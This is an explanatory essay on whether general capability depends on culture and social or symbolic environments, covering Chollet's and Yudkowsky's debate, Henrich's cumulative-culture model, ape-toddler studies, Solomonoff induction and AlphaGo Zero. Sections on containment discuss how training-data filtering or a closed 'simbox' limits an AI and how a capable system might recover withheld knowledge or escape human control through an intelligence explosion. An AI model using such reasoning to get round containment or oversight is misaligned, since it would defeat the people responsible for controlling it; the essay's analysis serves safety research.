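# Does General Capability Require a Rich Social and Symbolic Environment, and What Follows for Containing AI?

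## What the question asks

General capability is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have a good deal of it, and they develop it while growing up among other people, learning a language and using knowledge that earlier generations gathered. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over how much of human thought depends on that upbringing. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) raises the wider question of whether every learner, including a machine, needs a similar environment, or whether a good enough learner could become generally capable without one. The answer matters for AI safety because developers choose what an AI system learns from and could leave things out.

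The definition follows the one in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The two computer scientists went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and kept what most of them share: an individual deals with an environment, has some goal there which it may reach or miss, and has to learn because it cannot know the environment fully in advance. They then turned this into a formula. An agent π, which takes actions and receives perceptions and rewards, gets the score

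Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that would produce it, so that simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Teachers, language and childhood appear nowhere in the formula. Culture comes in only as a part of whatever environment the agent is in. The definition therefore leaves it open whether a capable agent needs culture.

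Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence in nearly the same way but deny that it can be measured on a single scale. They see no non-arbitrary way to weigh the many possible goals and environments against each other. A human in the deep sea or interstellar space, for example, achieves almost nothing. On this view, general capability varies by degree along many dimensions, so a claim that it "requires" something is incomplete unless it specifies roughly how much capability, and over which tasks.

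"Unfamiliar" comes in degrees as well. The AI researcher François Chollet describes three of them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A program that learns from many photographs of cats and dogs and then sorts new ones shows local generalisation. A robot that could walk into a strange kitchen and make a cup of coffee would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Most disputes about general capability concern this third kind.

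### Three senses of capability

A gifted girl born in 400 BCE in a farming village where nobody could read would have had the same kind of brain as a gifted child today, because the genes that guide human brain development have, as far as anyone knows, not changed much in the past 50,000 years (Stern, 2017, *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*). Had she grown up in a modern city, she would presumably have learned to read at six and perhaps gone on to calculus. In the village she would have learned about crops, animals, kinship and the gods. She would have had the sense of quantity that infants show by six months, when they can tell a larger collection from a smaller one if the ratio is big enough and can keep track of up to three objects. But she would not have had place-value numerals with a zero, which later spread from India through the Arabic countries to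 Europe. Without them, as Stern points out, she could not have used that sense as a modern schoolchild does.

People use "capability" for at least three things that come apart in her case.

She has the full ability to learn. Most standard intelligence tests would miss part of it because they are "static": they measure what a person knows and can solve on the day. Legg and Hutter observe that someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling could do badly on such a test, and that a "dynamic" test, in which an examiner sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each, would be fairer.

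Her current skills and knowledge are distinct from her ability to learn. She cannot do long division today, however talented she is. We naturally conflate skill and learning ability in people, because nobody is born knowing chess, and a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would be useful for much else. *On the Measure of Intelligence* warns against making the same inference about machines. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence, in which case it is no evidence of what else the program could learn.

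Capability can also mean the power to change the world. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. They argue that human techne has improved considerably over history while human intelligence has hardly changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a good example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A person from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The girl of 400 BCE would be further still from building one. Even if she knew the physics, she would need metal, tools, and other people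 to make the parts.

Whether capability requires culture is therefore at least three questions, about power over the world, present skills and the ability to learn. Few people dispute that power over the world requires culture, since no one person makes an air conditioner starting from ore. For present skills, the answer depends on the skill. People mainly disagree about the ability to learn, and the village girl is limited evidence on that question because she has parents, playmates and a language. Her case shows how far learning ability can exceed knowledge and power, but it cannot show whether she would have had that ability if she had grown up with no one.

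### Social and symbolic environments

A learner's social environment is the other agents it can watch, copy, compete with, cooperate with or be taught by. Its symbolic environment is the language, number systems, writing and other shared signs it meets. Culture is the knowledge and skill people learn from others, and it can accumulate over generations. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a modelling study of how brains and social learning evolved together, uses a standard test for accumulated culture: an individual could not have invented it alone in a lifetime.

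Social and symbolic environments usually occur together, but a castaway with a library has plenty of symbols and no company, while wolves live in groups without anything much like writing. The distinction is also blurred in places, because a text records what somebody wanted to tell somebody else. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, even describe books, films and the internet as "a thousand virtual social partners to learn from".

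"Rich" can also mean several things. An environment may be rich in amount, as when a child hears a great deal of speech, or in variety, which a million recordings of one sentence would lack. It may be rich in difficulty, with new problems always just beyond what the learner can do, or in accumulated knowledge. The girl's village has a fair amount of talk, much accumulated knowledge about soil and weather, and almost no mathematics. A program that plays millions of games of chess against itself has amount and difficulty, very little variety, and no accumulated knowledge except its own. Anyone who claims that capability needs a rich environment should explain which of these they mean, since an experiment that removes one may leave the others in place.

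### Four ways in which an environment can matter

Sometimes an environment acts as a trigger. A developing brain may need a certain input at a certain time to grow normally, even when the input carries little information. Fandakova and Hartley (2020), in *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence*, call such processes "experience-expectant" because the nervous system has evolved to expect particular inputs in particular windows of development. They contrast them with "experience-dependent" processes, the lasting changes that come from experiences which differ from person to person and may occur at any age. The standard example of an experience-expectant process is the development of sight. *Use it and/or lose it*, a paper on recovery from stroke, recounts that if one eye receives no visual stimulation early in life, the nerve fibres that serve the other eye take over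 more than their share of the visual cortex, and the change is hard to reverse. Yudkowsky points out in his reply for MIRI that a brain's need for an input does not reveal how much information the input supplies. The need for light therefore does not show that light contains the plan of the visual cortex.

An environment can also be a store of knowledge. The village girl does not have to discover which berries are poisonous, because her mother can tell her. *It's not who you know*, a study of innovation and imitation in children, notes that social learning lets people acquire and keep advances "without rediscovering them from scratch". The amount of information in the store matters very much, and a learner without access to it must find out the same things by itself or do without them. Trigger and store can be hard to tell apart. Young birds may never learn their native song unless they hear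 and copy it within a month or two of birth, according to Penhune and de Villers-Sidani (2014) in *Time for new thinking about sensitive periods*. The time limit suggests that the environment acts as a trigger, but it also supplies the song that the bird copies.

Other agents can also be a source of ever harder problems. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a one-player version of the board game Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game is deep enough to have occupied people for millennia. Even if the opponent knows nothing that the learner doesn't, each solution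 leads to a new problem as long as the opponent improves when the learner does. Leibo and colleagues call such a sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

Finally, a person can use parts of the environment as tools while thinking. Number words are the usual example. The language of the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, has no exact number words. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group*, Pirahã adults succeeded on several tasks that called for exact quantities but had trouble with larger sets and with sets they had to remember. This suggests that people can grasp exact quantity without number words, and that the words help them remember it. Colas and colleagues separate two claims that people often merge: that some kinds of thinking need language to develop, and that some thoughts are made of language. If only the first is true, an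 adult who lost language could go on thinking much as before.

Each of the four roles implies a different result when the environment is removed. If the environment is a trigger that has already taken effect, little should change. If it is a store, a learner keeps what it has already absorbed, but its successors start with less. If it is a source of problems, improvement stops. If it is a tool, performance drops immediately. Speech may play all four roles for a child, which is one reason it is so hard to tell exactly what a deprived child lost.

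### How AI systems learn

Most of today's general AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with some standard and changes the weights to reduce the error. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the network learns patterns this way that no programmer wrote into it.

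Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. A program cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. During this process, the model has no conversations and nobody to act upon. But it can predict text better if it has learned the grammar, facts and patterns of argument in it, and the text contains much of what people know.

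Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. In chess the reward could be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which an agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. TD-Gammon, an early self-play program, reached the level of human experts at backgammon.

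Pretraining gives a model a vast symbolic environment but only indirect exposure to social life. In self-play, an agent has copies of itself to play with or against, but no language and no knowledge passed down from people. Language model developers commonly pretrain a model and then apply reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 more of the improvement has come from the later stages of training and from extra computation when the model is in use. This makes it harder to judge how much of a model's capability comes from human text.

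### Why safety researchers care

If general capability needs some ingredient that developers can withhold, they could limit an AI system's capability by withholding it. Containment here means limiting what an AI system learns from or can act on, so that it can do less harm. A modest form is data filtering, in which developers remove material such as text on making weapons from a model's training data. Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them and users can strip out many safeguards by further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, ranks careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A much more ambitious form is AI researcher Jacob Cannell's "simbox", a simulated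 world, closed off from ours, in which AI agents would grow up and undergo tests.

How well filtering contains a model depends on the distinctions above. Filtering directly changes what a model knows now but may not change its ability to learn, in which case the model could later pick up the missing knowledge from a document a user supplies. If human text matters mainly as a store of knowledge, a gap in the text should produce a gap in the model, unless the model can work out the missing part from the rest. If capability depends instead on a supply of hard problems, a developer could remove all human text and still end up with a very capable agent. Jebari and Lundborg infer from their distinction that machines would overtake human techne slowly rather than in an explosion, and that human organisations could therefore keep control of them.

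### Three views

On the culture view, which Chollet defended in the essay that drew Yudkowsky's reply, general capability comes largely from the people and accumulated knowledge around a learner, and a learner cut off from them would remain limited however good its brain or algorithm. On the learner view, a good enough learning system needs only sufficient experience of a world with regularities, and children depend on other people because of how humans evolved. On the open-ended play view, other agents matter but need not be human or have any human culture, because agents that compete and cooperate may keep setting one another new problems. According to *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), interacting agents are of interest now because they can produce new data, which becomes the bottleneck in AI progress as algorithms get better at absorbing existing data.

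The views differ on whether human company and language give a child a trigger that carries little information or a large stock of knowledge and methods. They also differ on whether a learner could rebuild such a stock for itself, from experience or from play with its own kind, and how much time and computation that would take. A third disagreement is whether skill gained in a closed game or a simulated world would transfer to the open-ended variety of tasks people face. The most pressing disagreement for containment is over how much of a missing piece of human knowledge a capable system could recover from the pieces that remain.

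## The view that capability comes from culture

In 2017 François Chollet used the culture view to argue against the idea of an "intelligence explosion". In that scenario someone builds a machine slightly better than people at solving problems in general, the machine designs a better one, and before long its successors are far beyond human intelligence. Chollet lists the essay on his website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Part of it concerns self-improving systems, which he expects to run into bottlenecks. The rest is about where human ability comes from, and the argument goes roughly like this:

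1. People who grow up without culture achieve very little.
2. People of different eras can do very different things, and what separates them is their culture, not their brains.
3. Human intelligence therefore lies largely in civilisation, in the form of language, books, tools and other people.
4. A machine brain would depend on its surroundings as a human brain does.
5. A better machine brain would therefore not go far by itself.

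Chollet cites feral children as evidence for the first premise, and concludes that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". For the second, he imagines a gifted person of 10,000 years ago who, much like the village girl of 400 BCE, knew only one language, probably with fewer than 5,000 words. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's description of a modern scientist, who hands so much of a problem over to computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation that the thinking in the scientist's own head may matter no more than one transistor on a chip. Chollet thinks an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person of today.

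Chollet also argues that if the brain set the limit, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world, and they don't. This is the weakest part of the essay. As Yudkowsky replied for MIRI, Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. All humans have nearly the same brain, so comparing them reveals little about what a very different one could do. Crivello objects that individuals matter more than Chollet allows, since Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk while many professors had more time, better libraries and cleverer colleagues. That is true, but Einstein could do it only because he had the physics of his day to work on. Talent may determine who makes the next discovery, but not which discoveries are possible at the time.

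Chollet has since emphasized the learner more. In 2017 he denied that general intelligence exists, but his website now lists algorithms capable of "autonomous abstraction (i.e. general intelligence)" among his main interests. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that simply making models larger has reached its limit, and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems by themselves. In an October 2025 remark that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Chollet wrote that understanding is "always self-built" and does not come from passively taking in content.

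His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this kind of adaptation. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, gives AI agents unfamiliar tasks that people can master, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Newer models have scored higher. These scores are evidence that language models can cope with novelty, but they are not evidence against the culture view, because the models had learned from an enormous amount of human text before they were tested.

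People still disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automated AI research could set one off. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes the case for scepticism.

### Cumulative culture

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains how a society could acquire skills that none of its members could have invented. People tend to imitate whoever is best at something, and most end up worse than the person they copied. Occasionally someone ends up better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that person instead. Henrich argues that copying preserves these lucky errors and successful experiments, which drive much of the improvement in human technology.

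His example is the bone-tipped arrow of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and small mistakes in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers greatly affected how it flew. A clever stranger with all the materials would be unlikely to work out the whole procedure.

If skills depend on copying, people should be able to lose them without any change in their brains. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of those and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in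 layers 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools were gone. Henrich believes the Tasmanians also lost warm clothing and probably fishing, though some archaeologists doubt that they ever fished. He rejects the idea that they had simply adapted to a harsh maritime climate, because the people of Tierra del Fuego, where it is colder, had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes.

### Toddlers and apes

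Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn some things from one another, but they don't make bone-tipped arrows. Anyone who explains human success by culture therefore has to explain why only humans have so much of it. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) proposes that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others. Children develop these skills early and use them to acquire everything else. On this hypothesis, a child outside any human culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills". The rival hypothesis is that humans have more general intelligence, and so do better at everything.

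If humans have greater general intelligence than apes, toddlers should do better than apes on every kind of problem. If humans mainly have better social learning, toddlers should do better only on social problems, because school and writing have not yet had time to improve their other skills. Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to children and to two species of great ape. In the physical tasks, the subjects had to track a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, pick the larger of two quantities, or reach something with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to solve a problem after watching someone else solve it, follow a person's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

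| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 105 | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | about 59% | 33–36% |

The toddlers and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were better at using the stick and combining quantities. On the social tasks, the toddlers got about twice as many right as either ape species.

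This is good evidence that human children are unusually strong at social learning from an early age, but weaker evidence that they have no general advantage. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a toddler who matches them at two and a half may well have better general learning ability and have had less time to use it. The experimenter was always human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. The children had also been talking for about a year, so the test cannot separate social skills they were born with from ones they had learned at home. The claim about a child outside all culture follows from the hypothesis, but the experiment included no such child.

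### How many people a skill needs

Henrich's 2004 paper also has a mathematical model of how a society gains or loses a skill. In the model, N people each have a skill level z, with an average of z̄. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person, whose level is z_h. The most likely result is z_h − α, where α is the typical loss in copying, and β measures how widely the learners' results spread around that value. A skill that is hard to learn by watching has a large α. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, so a few learners do better than the person they copied.

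His equation follows from two facts about that curve. Its average lies 0.577β above its most likely value, so the new generation's average is

z_h − α + 0.577β.

The other fact concerns the best of N people. If the older generation's skills have the same spread, then the best of them will, on average, be β ln N above the group's average, because the highest of N draws from a Gumbel curve follows the same curve moved up by that amount. Replacing z_h with z̄ + β ln N and subtracting the old average gives the change per generation:

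Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Copying errors pull the average down by α. Having many people to choose from pushes it up, because a larger group has a better best member. The skill stops declining when the two balance, which happens at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

When α/β is 7, the exponent is 6.423 and N* is about 616 people. About 83 people are enough for an easier skill with a ratio of 5, while a harder one with a ratio of 8 takes about 1,674. If β is 1 and α is 8, the average rises by 0.87 per generation in a population of 4,000 but falls by 0.52 in a population of 1,000, even though the people are just as clever and try just as hard.

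Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He excludes children, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and gets about 1,000 learners, or 800 if he also excludes the old. By his equation, 800 people can maintain any skill whose ratio is below about 7.3. Simple skills should therefore survive or even improve while harder ones decay. He points out that Tasmanian stone tools got somewhat better in the same period that bone tools disappeared.

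The numbers are only illustrations, since Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool and hoped experimental archaeologists would supply them. The effect of population is also logarithmic, so doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β per generation, whether the group grows from 50 to 100 or from 5 million to 10 million.

### Testing the model

Maxime Derex, an evolutionary biologist then at the University of Montpellier, tested the idea in a laboratory. His team put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for 15 rounds of a computer game, as Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes. The players saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net, then tried to copy or improve the designs. Larger groups developed better versions and were less likely to lose either design.

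Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. They reasoned that a group of 16 is much more likely than a pair to include somebody who can still make the net, so the large groups should have kept it more often than they did. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that each player had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end. A pair would then lose the net 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and a group of 16 only about 3% of the time. The observed losses did not differ significantly from those expected from such figures. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make the net, but that difference was not significant either.

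The experiment therefore supports only the modest claim that a skill is more likely to survive in a larger group because it is less likely that everyone will drop it. This is close to the mechanism in Henrich's model, where a large group also benefits from having more people to choose from. But drawing nets on a screen for 15 rounds is very different from making tools over thousands of years.

The archaeology is more contentious. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute both Henrich's model and the Tasmanian case. They point out that in many small societies children mostly learn from their parents, not from the most skilled person available. If everybody learns only from a parent, or copies whatever is most common, population size no longer matters. They also argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians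 are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to make. If they lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, their case doesn't fit Henrich's model, which explains the loss of difficult skills.

The critics also counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food running out. Two found that population size mattered and six did not. The result may depend on the type of society. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. Several surveys of hunter-gatherers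 have found risk to be a better predictor than population size, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, a 2024 paper on human behavioural evolution.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answer that the 2004 paper already included learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Change becomes slower, but the threshold N* stays the same unless p is zero. They cite evidence that people in small societies commonly start with what their parents do and switch when they see somebody do better. They also object to how the unfavourable studies count people. The model depends on how many people share information, and a band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. This objection is fair, but it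 makes the theory harder to test, because a census does not measure the size of the pool. They leave the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on it.

On present evidence, population size is at best one of several influences on toolkits, and the Tasmanian story is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The culture view could still be right, because Vaesen and colleagues doubt only that population size explains why toolkits grow and shrink. They do not dispute that people learn toolmaking from one another. The explanations they prefer, such as specialised trades or the risk of shortage, still involve skills that no one invents alone.

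### From humans to other learners

Even if most human skill lies in culture, Chollet needs his fourth premise to conclude that a machine would have to get its skill there too. The research on humans and apes doesn't establish that premise, because it shows only where one kind of learner gets its abilities.

Henrich's own equation is a reason to be careful about applying this view to AI. Humans need a large population to keep a hard skill because each learner has to reconstruct it by watching someone, and loses something in the process. Henrich notes that with perfect copying, α and β are both zero, so average skill cannot fall even in a population of one. Computer programs can make perfect copies. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he complains that every new human has to start from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". In the model, though, perfect copying also stops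 all improvement, since no one ever does better than the person they copied. A machine would need another way to generate variations and select the good ones.

Yudkowsky also observes that human civilisation had no teachers, because "we didn't learn from aliens". Everything in culture was first found by someone who could not look it up, so culture cannot be necessary for every possible learner or group of learners. The remaining question is how much experience and how many lifetimes of thought the rediscovery would take. Yudkowsky thinks that human groups are a poor guide to this. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together on the internet, so a thousand brains do not add up to a thousand times the thinking. But Kasparov had himself grown up on generations of chess knowledge, so although the game shows that crowds combine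 their thinking badly, it does not show what a single mind could do without any inherited knowledge.

A different problem with the last step is that the machine need not be alone. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that influential people rarely owe their influence to intelligence alone. But he expects that simulating a population of average humans, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate scientific discovery. Crivello likewise notes that whoever builds one capable AI can run a million. If civilisation makes people capable, then many machines that share what they find might form something like a civilisation of their own. They could also read what humans have written. Even if Chollet's premises are all true, they therefore limit an AI cut off from human knowledge much more than one with internet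 access.

For an AI that *is* cut off, proponents of the culture view have a better argument than the analogy with human brains. Henrich points out that after a few generations a society has already made the improvements that ordinary experience and deduction suggest. The remaining improvements are hard to work out by thinking, and people find them through accidents and trials over many lives. On this account, culture compensates for people's limited memory, but it also preserves the results of a very large number of trials, which a learner without that record would have to repeat, however intelligent it is. Jacob Cannell's claim that training data limits what an AI can become, which matters for his simbox proposal, has a similar basis.

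This reply still does not show that the trials would take a machine as long as they took us. A better reasoner can skip many of them, and Yudkowsky is right that needing some experience does not mean needing a great deal. How many it can skip probably depends on the subject. A computer can play a game of Go in moments and know for certain who won, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without studying any of their games. But testing whether a plant cures a fever requires giving it to sick people and waiting, or simulating the human body well enough to replace them. Building that simulation would take much of the knowledge that the learner was supposed to do without.

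## The view that a good learner needs only experience

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet for MIRI also gives an account of what makes a learner general. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has little to do with our world, which is full of patterns that most possible problems lack. He therefore ranks learning rules by the range of patterned environments they can master. Teachers and culture play no part in the ranking, and he attributes children's need for other people to how humans evolved.

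### From coin flips to every computable pattern

His examples are rules for predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. If that is the coin's true frequency, no rule can do better. But the rule never learns, so it does badly with most other coins.

Laplace's rule of succession can learn any fixed frequency. Someone who uses it starts out thinking that the coin's frequency of heads, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After M heads and N tails, each value of θ gets a weight proportional to θ^M · (1 − θ)^N, which is how probable those flips would be if θ were the true frequency. The probability of heads on the next flip is the average of θ under these weights:

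P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6, leaving 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 0.665, close to the observed two thirds. If the true frequency is 0.73, Yudkowsky expects the rule to give about 3/4 within a dozen flips and about 0.73 after a couple of hundred. Someone who knew the frequency in advance would predict better at first but have little advantage in the long run. In this simple case, a few hundred flips can substitute for knowledge that a teacher could have supplied.

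But experience helps only a learner that can represent the pattern. If the coin repeats HTT forever, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads and stays there. A person soon notices the cycle and predicts every flip correctly. People are therefore more general learners than Laplace's rule, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to think they are the most general learners possible.

He ranks Solomonoff induction highest. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised this method in the 1960s. It treats every computer program that could generate the data as a hypothesis. A program K bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. With a suitable code, the weights add up to no more than 1. To predict the next symbol, the method discards the programs that got an earlier symbol wrong and takes a weighted vote of the rest.

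A short argument shows how few mistakes this method makes. Suppose the data are a string of 0s and 1s, the shortest program that generates the string is K bits long, and the predictor always guesses the more probable symbol. When it guesses wrong, at most half of the remaining weight was on the right symbol, so at least half disappears. The total weight can never fall below 2^(−K), because the true program is never wrong and keeps its weight. The total can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes. If the shortest program is 100 bits long, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the string is. The same bound follows from an inequality in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. Solomonoff proved a similar result for environments with an element of chance. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this result,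 which says that the total expected squared difference between the method's probabilities and the true ones is limited by the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities.

### What the bound leaves out

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. No general method can determine whether a program that has produced no output so far ever will, so nobody can compute the weights exactly. Even a simplified version is infeasible by brute force. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to test them all.

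The bound counts mistakes but not the computation needed between them. This matters for the dispute with Chollet, because a teacher can save a learner computation as well as experience. If someone tells you that a string of 0s and 1s is the binary expansion of π, you could in principle have worked that out yourself, but they may have saved you a very long search. Solomonoff's theorem therefore cannot show that a learner we could build would do well without culture.

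The bound is also weak where the world is complicated. Yudkowsky expects a Solomonoff predictor to do well only when the shortest program for an environment is much shorter than the data the predictor observes. The basic laws of physics may have a short program, but the names of the kings of France presumably don't follow from one, so a learner has to see them somewhere or be told.

Some mistakes also matter much more than others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of the bound for decisions with unequal losses, as long as there is a maximum loss. But this version is for a setting where the learner's choices do not affect what it observes next. That condition fails for a learner that has to eat berries to find out which are poisonous, because a poisonous one could kill it and prevent any further observations.

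Practical learners can at best approximate Solomonoff's method. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much prediction error the approximation can add. Let η be the number of bits by which a trained predictor's average loss exceeds the ideal predictor's. Averaged over environments in the proportions used for training, the extra prediction error is only on the order of η. But in a single environment whose shortest program is K bits long, it can be on the order of η · 2^K. Ignoring constant factors, when η is 0.01 and K is 20, the ideal predictor's total error is about 20, while the approximation's could be over 10,000.

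In their proof, Li and Teng take an opening sequence that almost never comes up in training and replace the predictions that follow it with coin tosses. The average loss hardly changes, but the predictor is now useless in any environment that begins with that sequence. This is a worst case, and trained networks need not fail so badly, but it shows that a low average loss does not guarantee good performance in unfamiliar environments.

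### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a practical learner doesn't need human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It was given the rules of Go but no human games. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had first learned to imitate moves from a large collection of human games.

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so at first it plays more or less at random. The program plays complete games against itself. Before each move, it uses the network to search promising continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the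 search selected and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the searches better in the next round of games.

DeepMind reported the results in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version. The second match is the better test of whether human games help, because Master used the same learning method but began with human games. But Master also relied on board features that its programmers had chosen by hand, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of human games.

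DeepMind also trained a network of the same design solely to imitate human experts. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player could beat it within a day of training. Playing Go well is a different skill from predicting expert moves and does not require it.

Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin are partners at Sequoia Capital, which invests in a company founded by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they credit the removal of human data with raising AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A gap of 1,300 Elo points means the weaker player should win about one game in 1,800. But not all of this gain can come from leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero, the version trained without them, also had a different and simpler design.

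Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The rules are exact and fit in a small program, so practice in the simulator is practice at the real game. Each game takes little computation and ends with a clear winner. Someone who wants to run a business or reduce crime has no such simulator, and may not find out for years, if ever, whether a decision was right. Silver accepts that this is a serious gap. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, acknowledge that agents of this type did not progress from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined ones.

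Yudkowsky argues that human civilisation, like AlphaGo Zero, taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", although it had neither a rulebook nor a score. He sees no sharp line between Laplace's rule, AlphaGo Zero, a human and a Solomonoff predictor, since each learns a broader class of problems than the one before. He therefore sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass people at reasoning and science as AlphaGo Zero surpassed them at Go, though he knows of no theorem that settles the matter.

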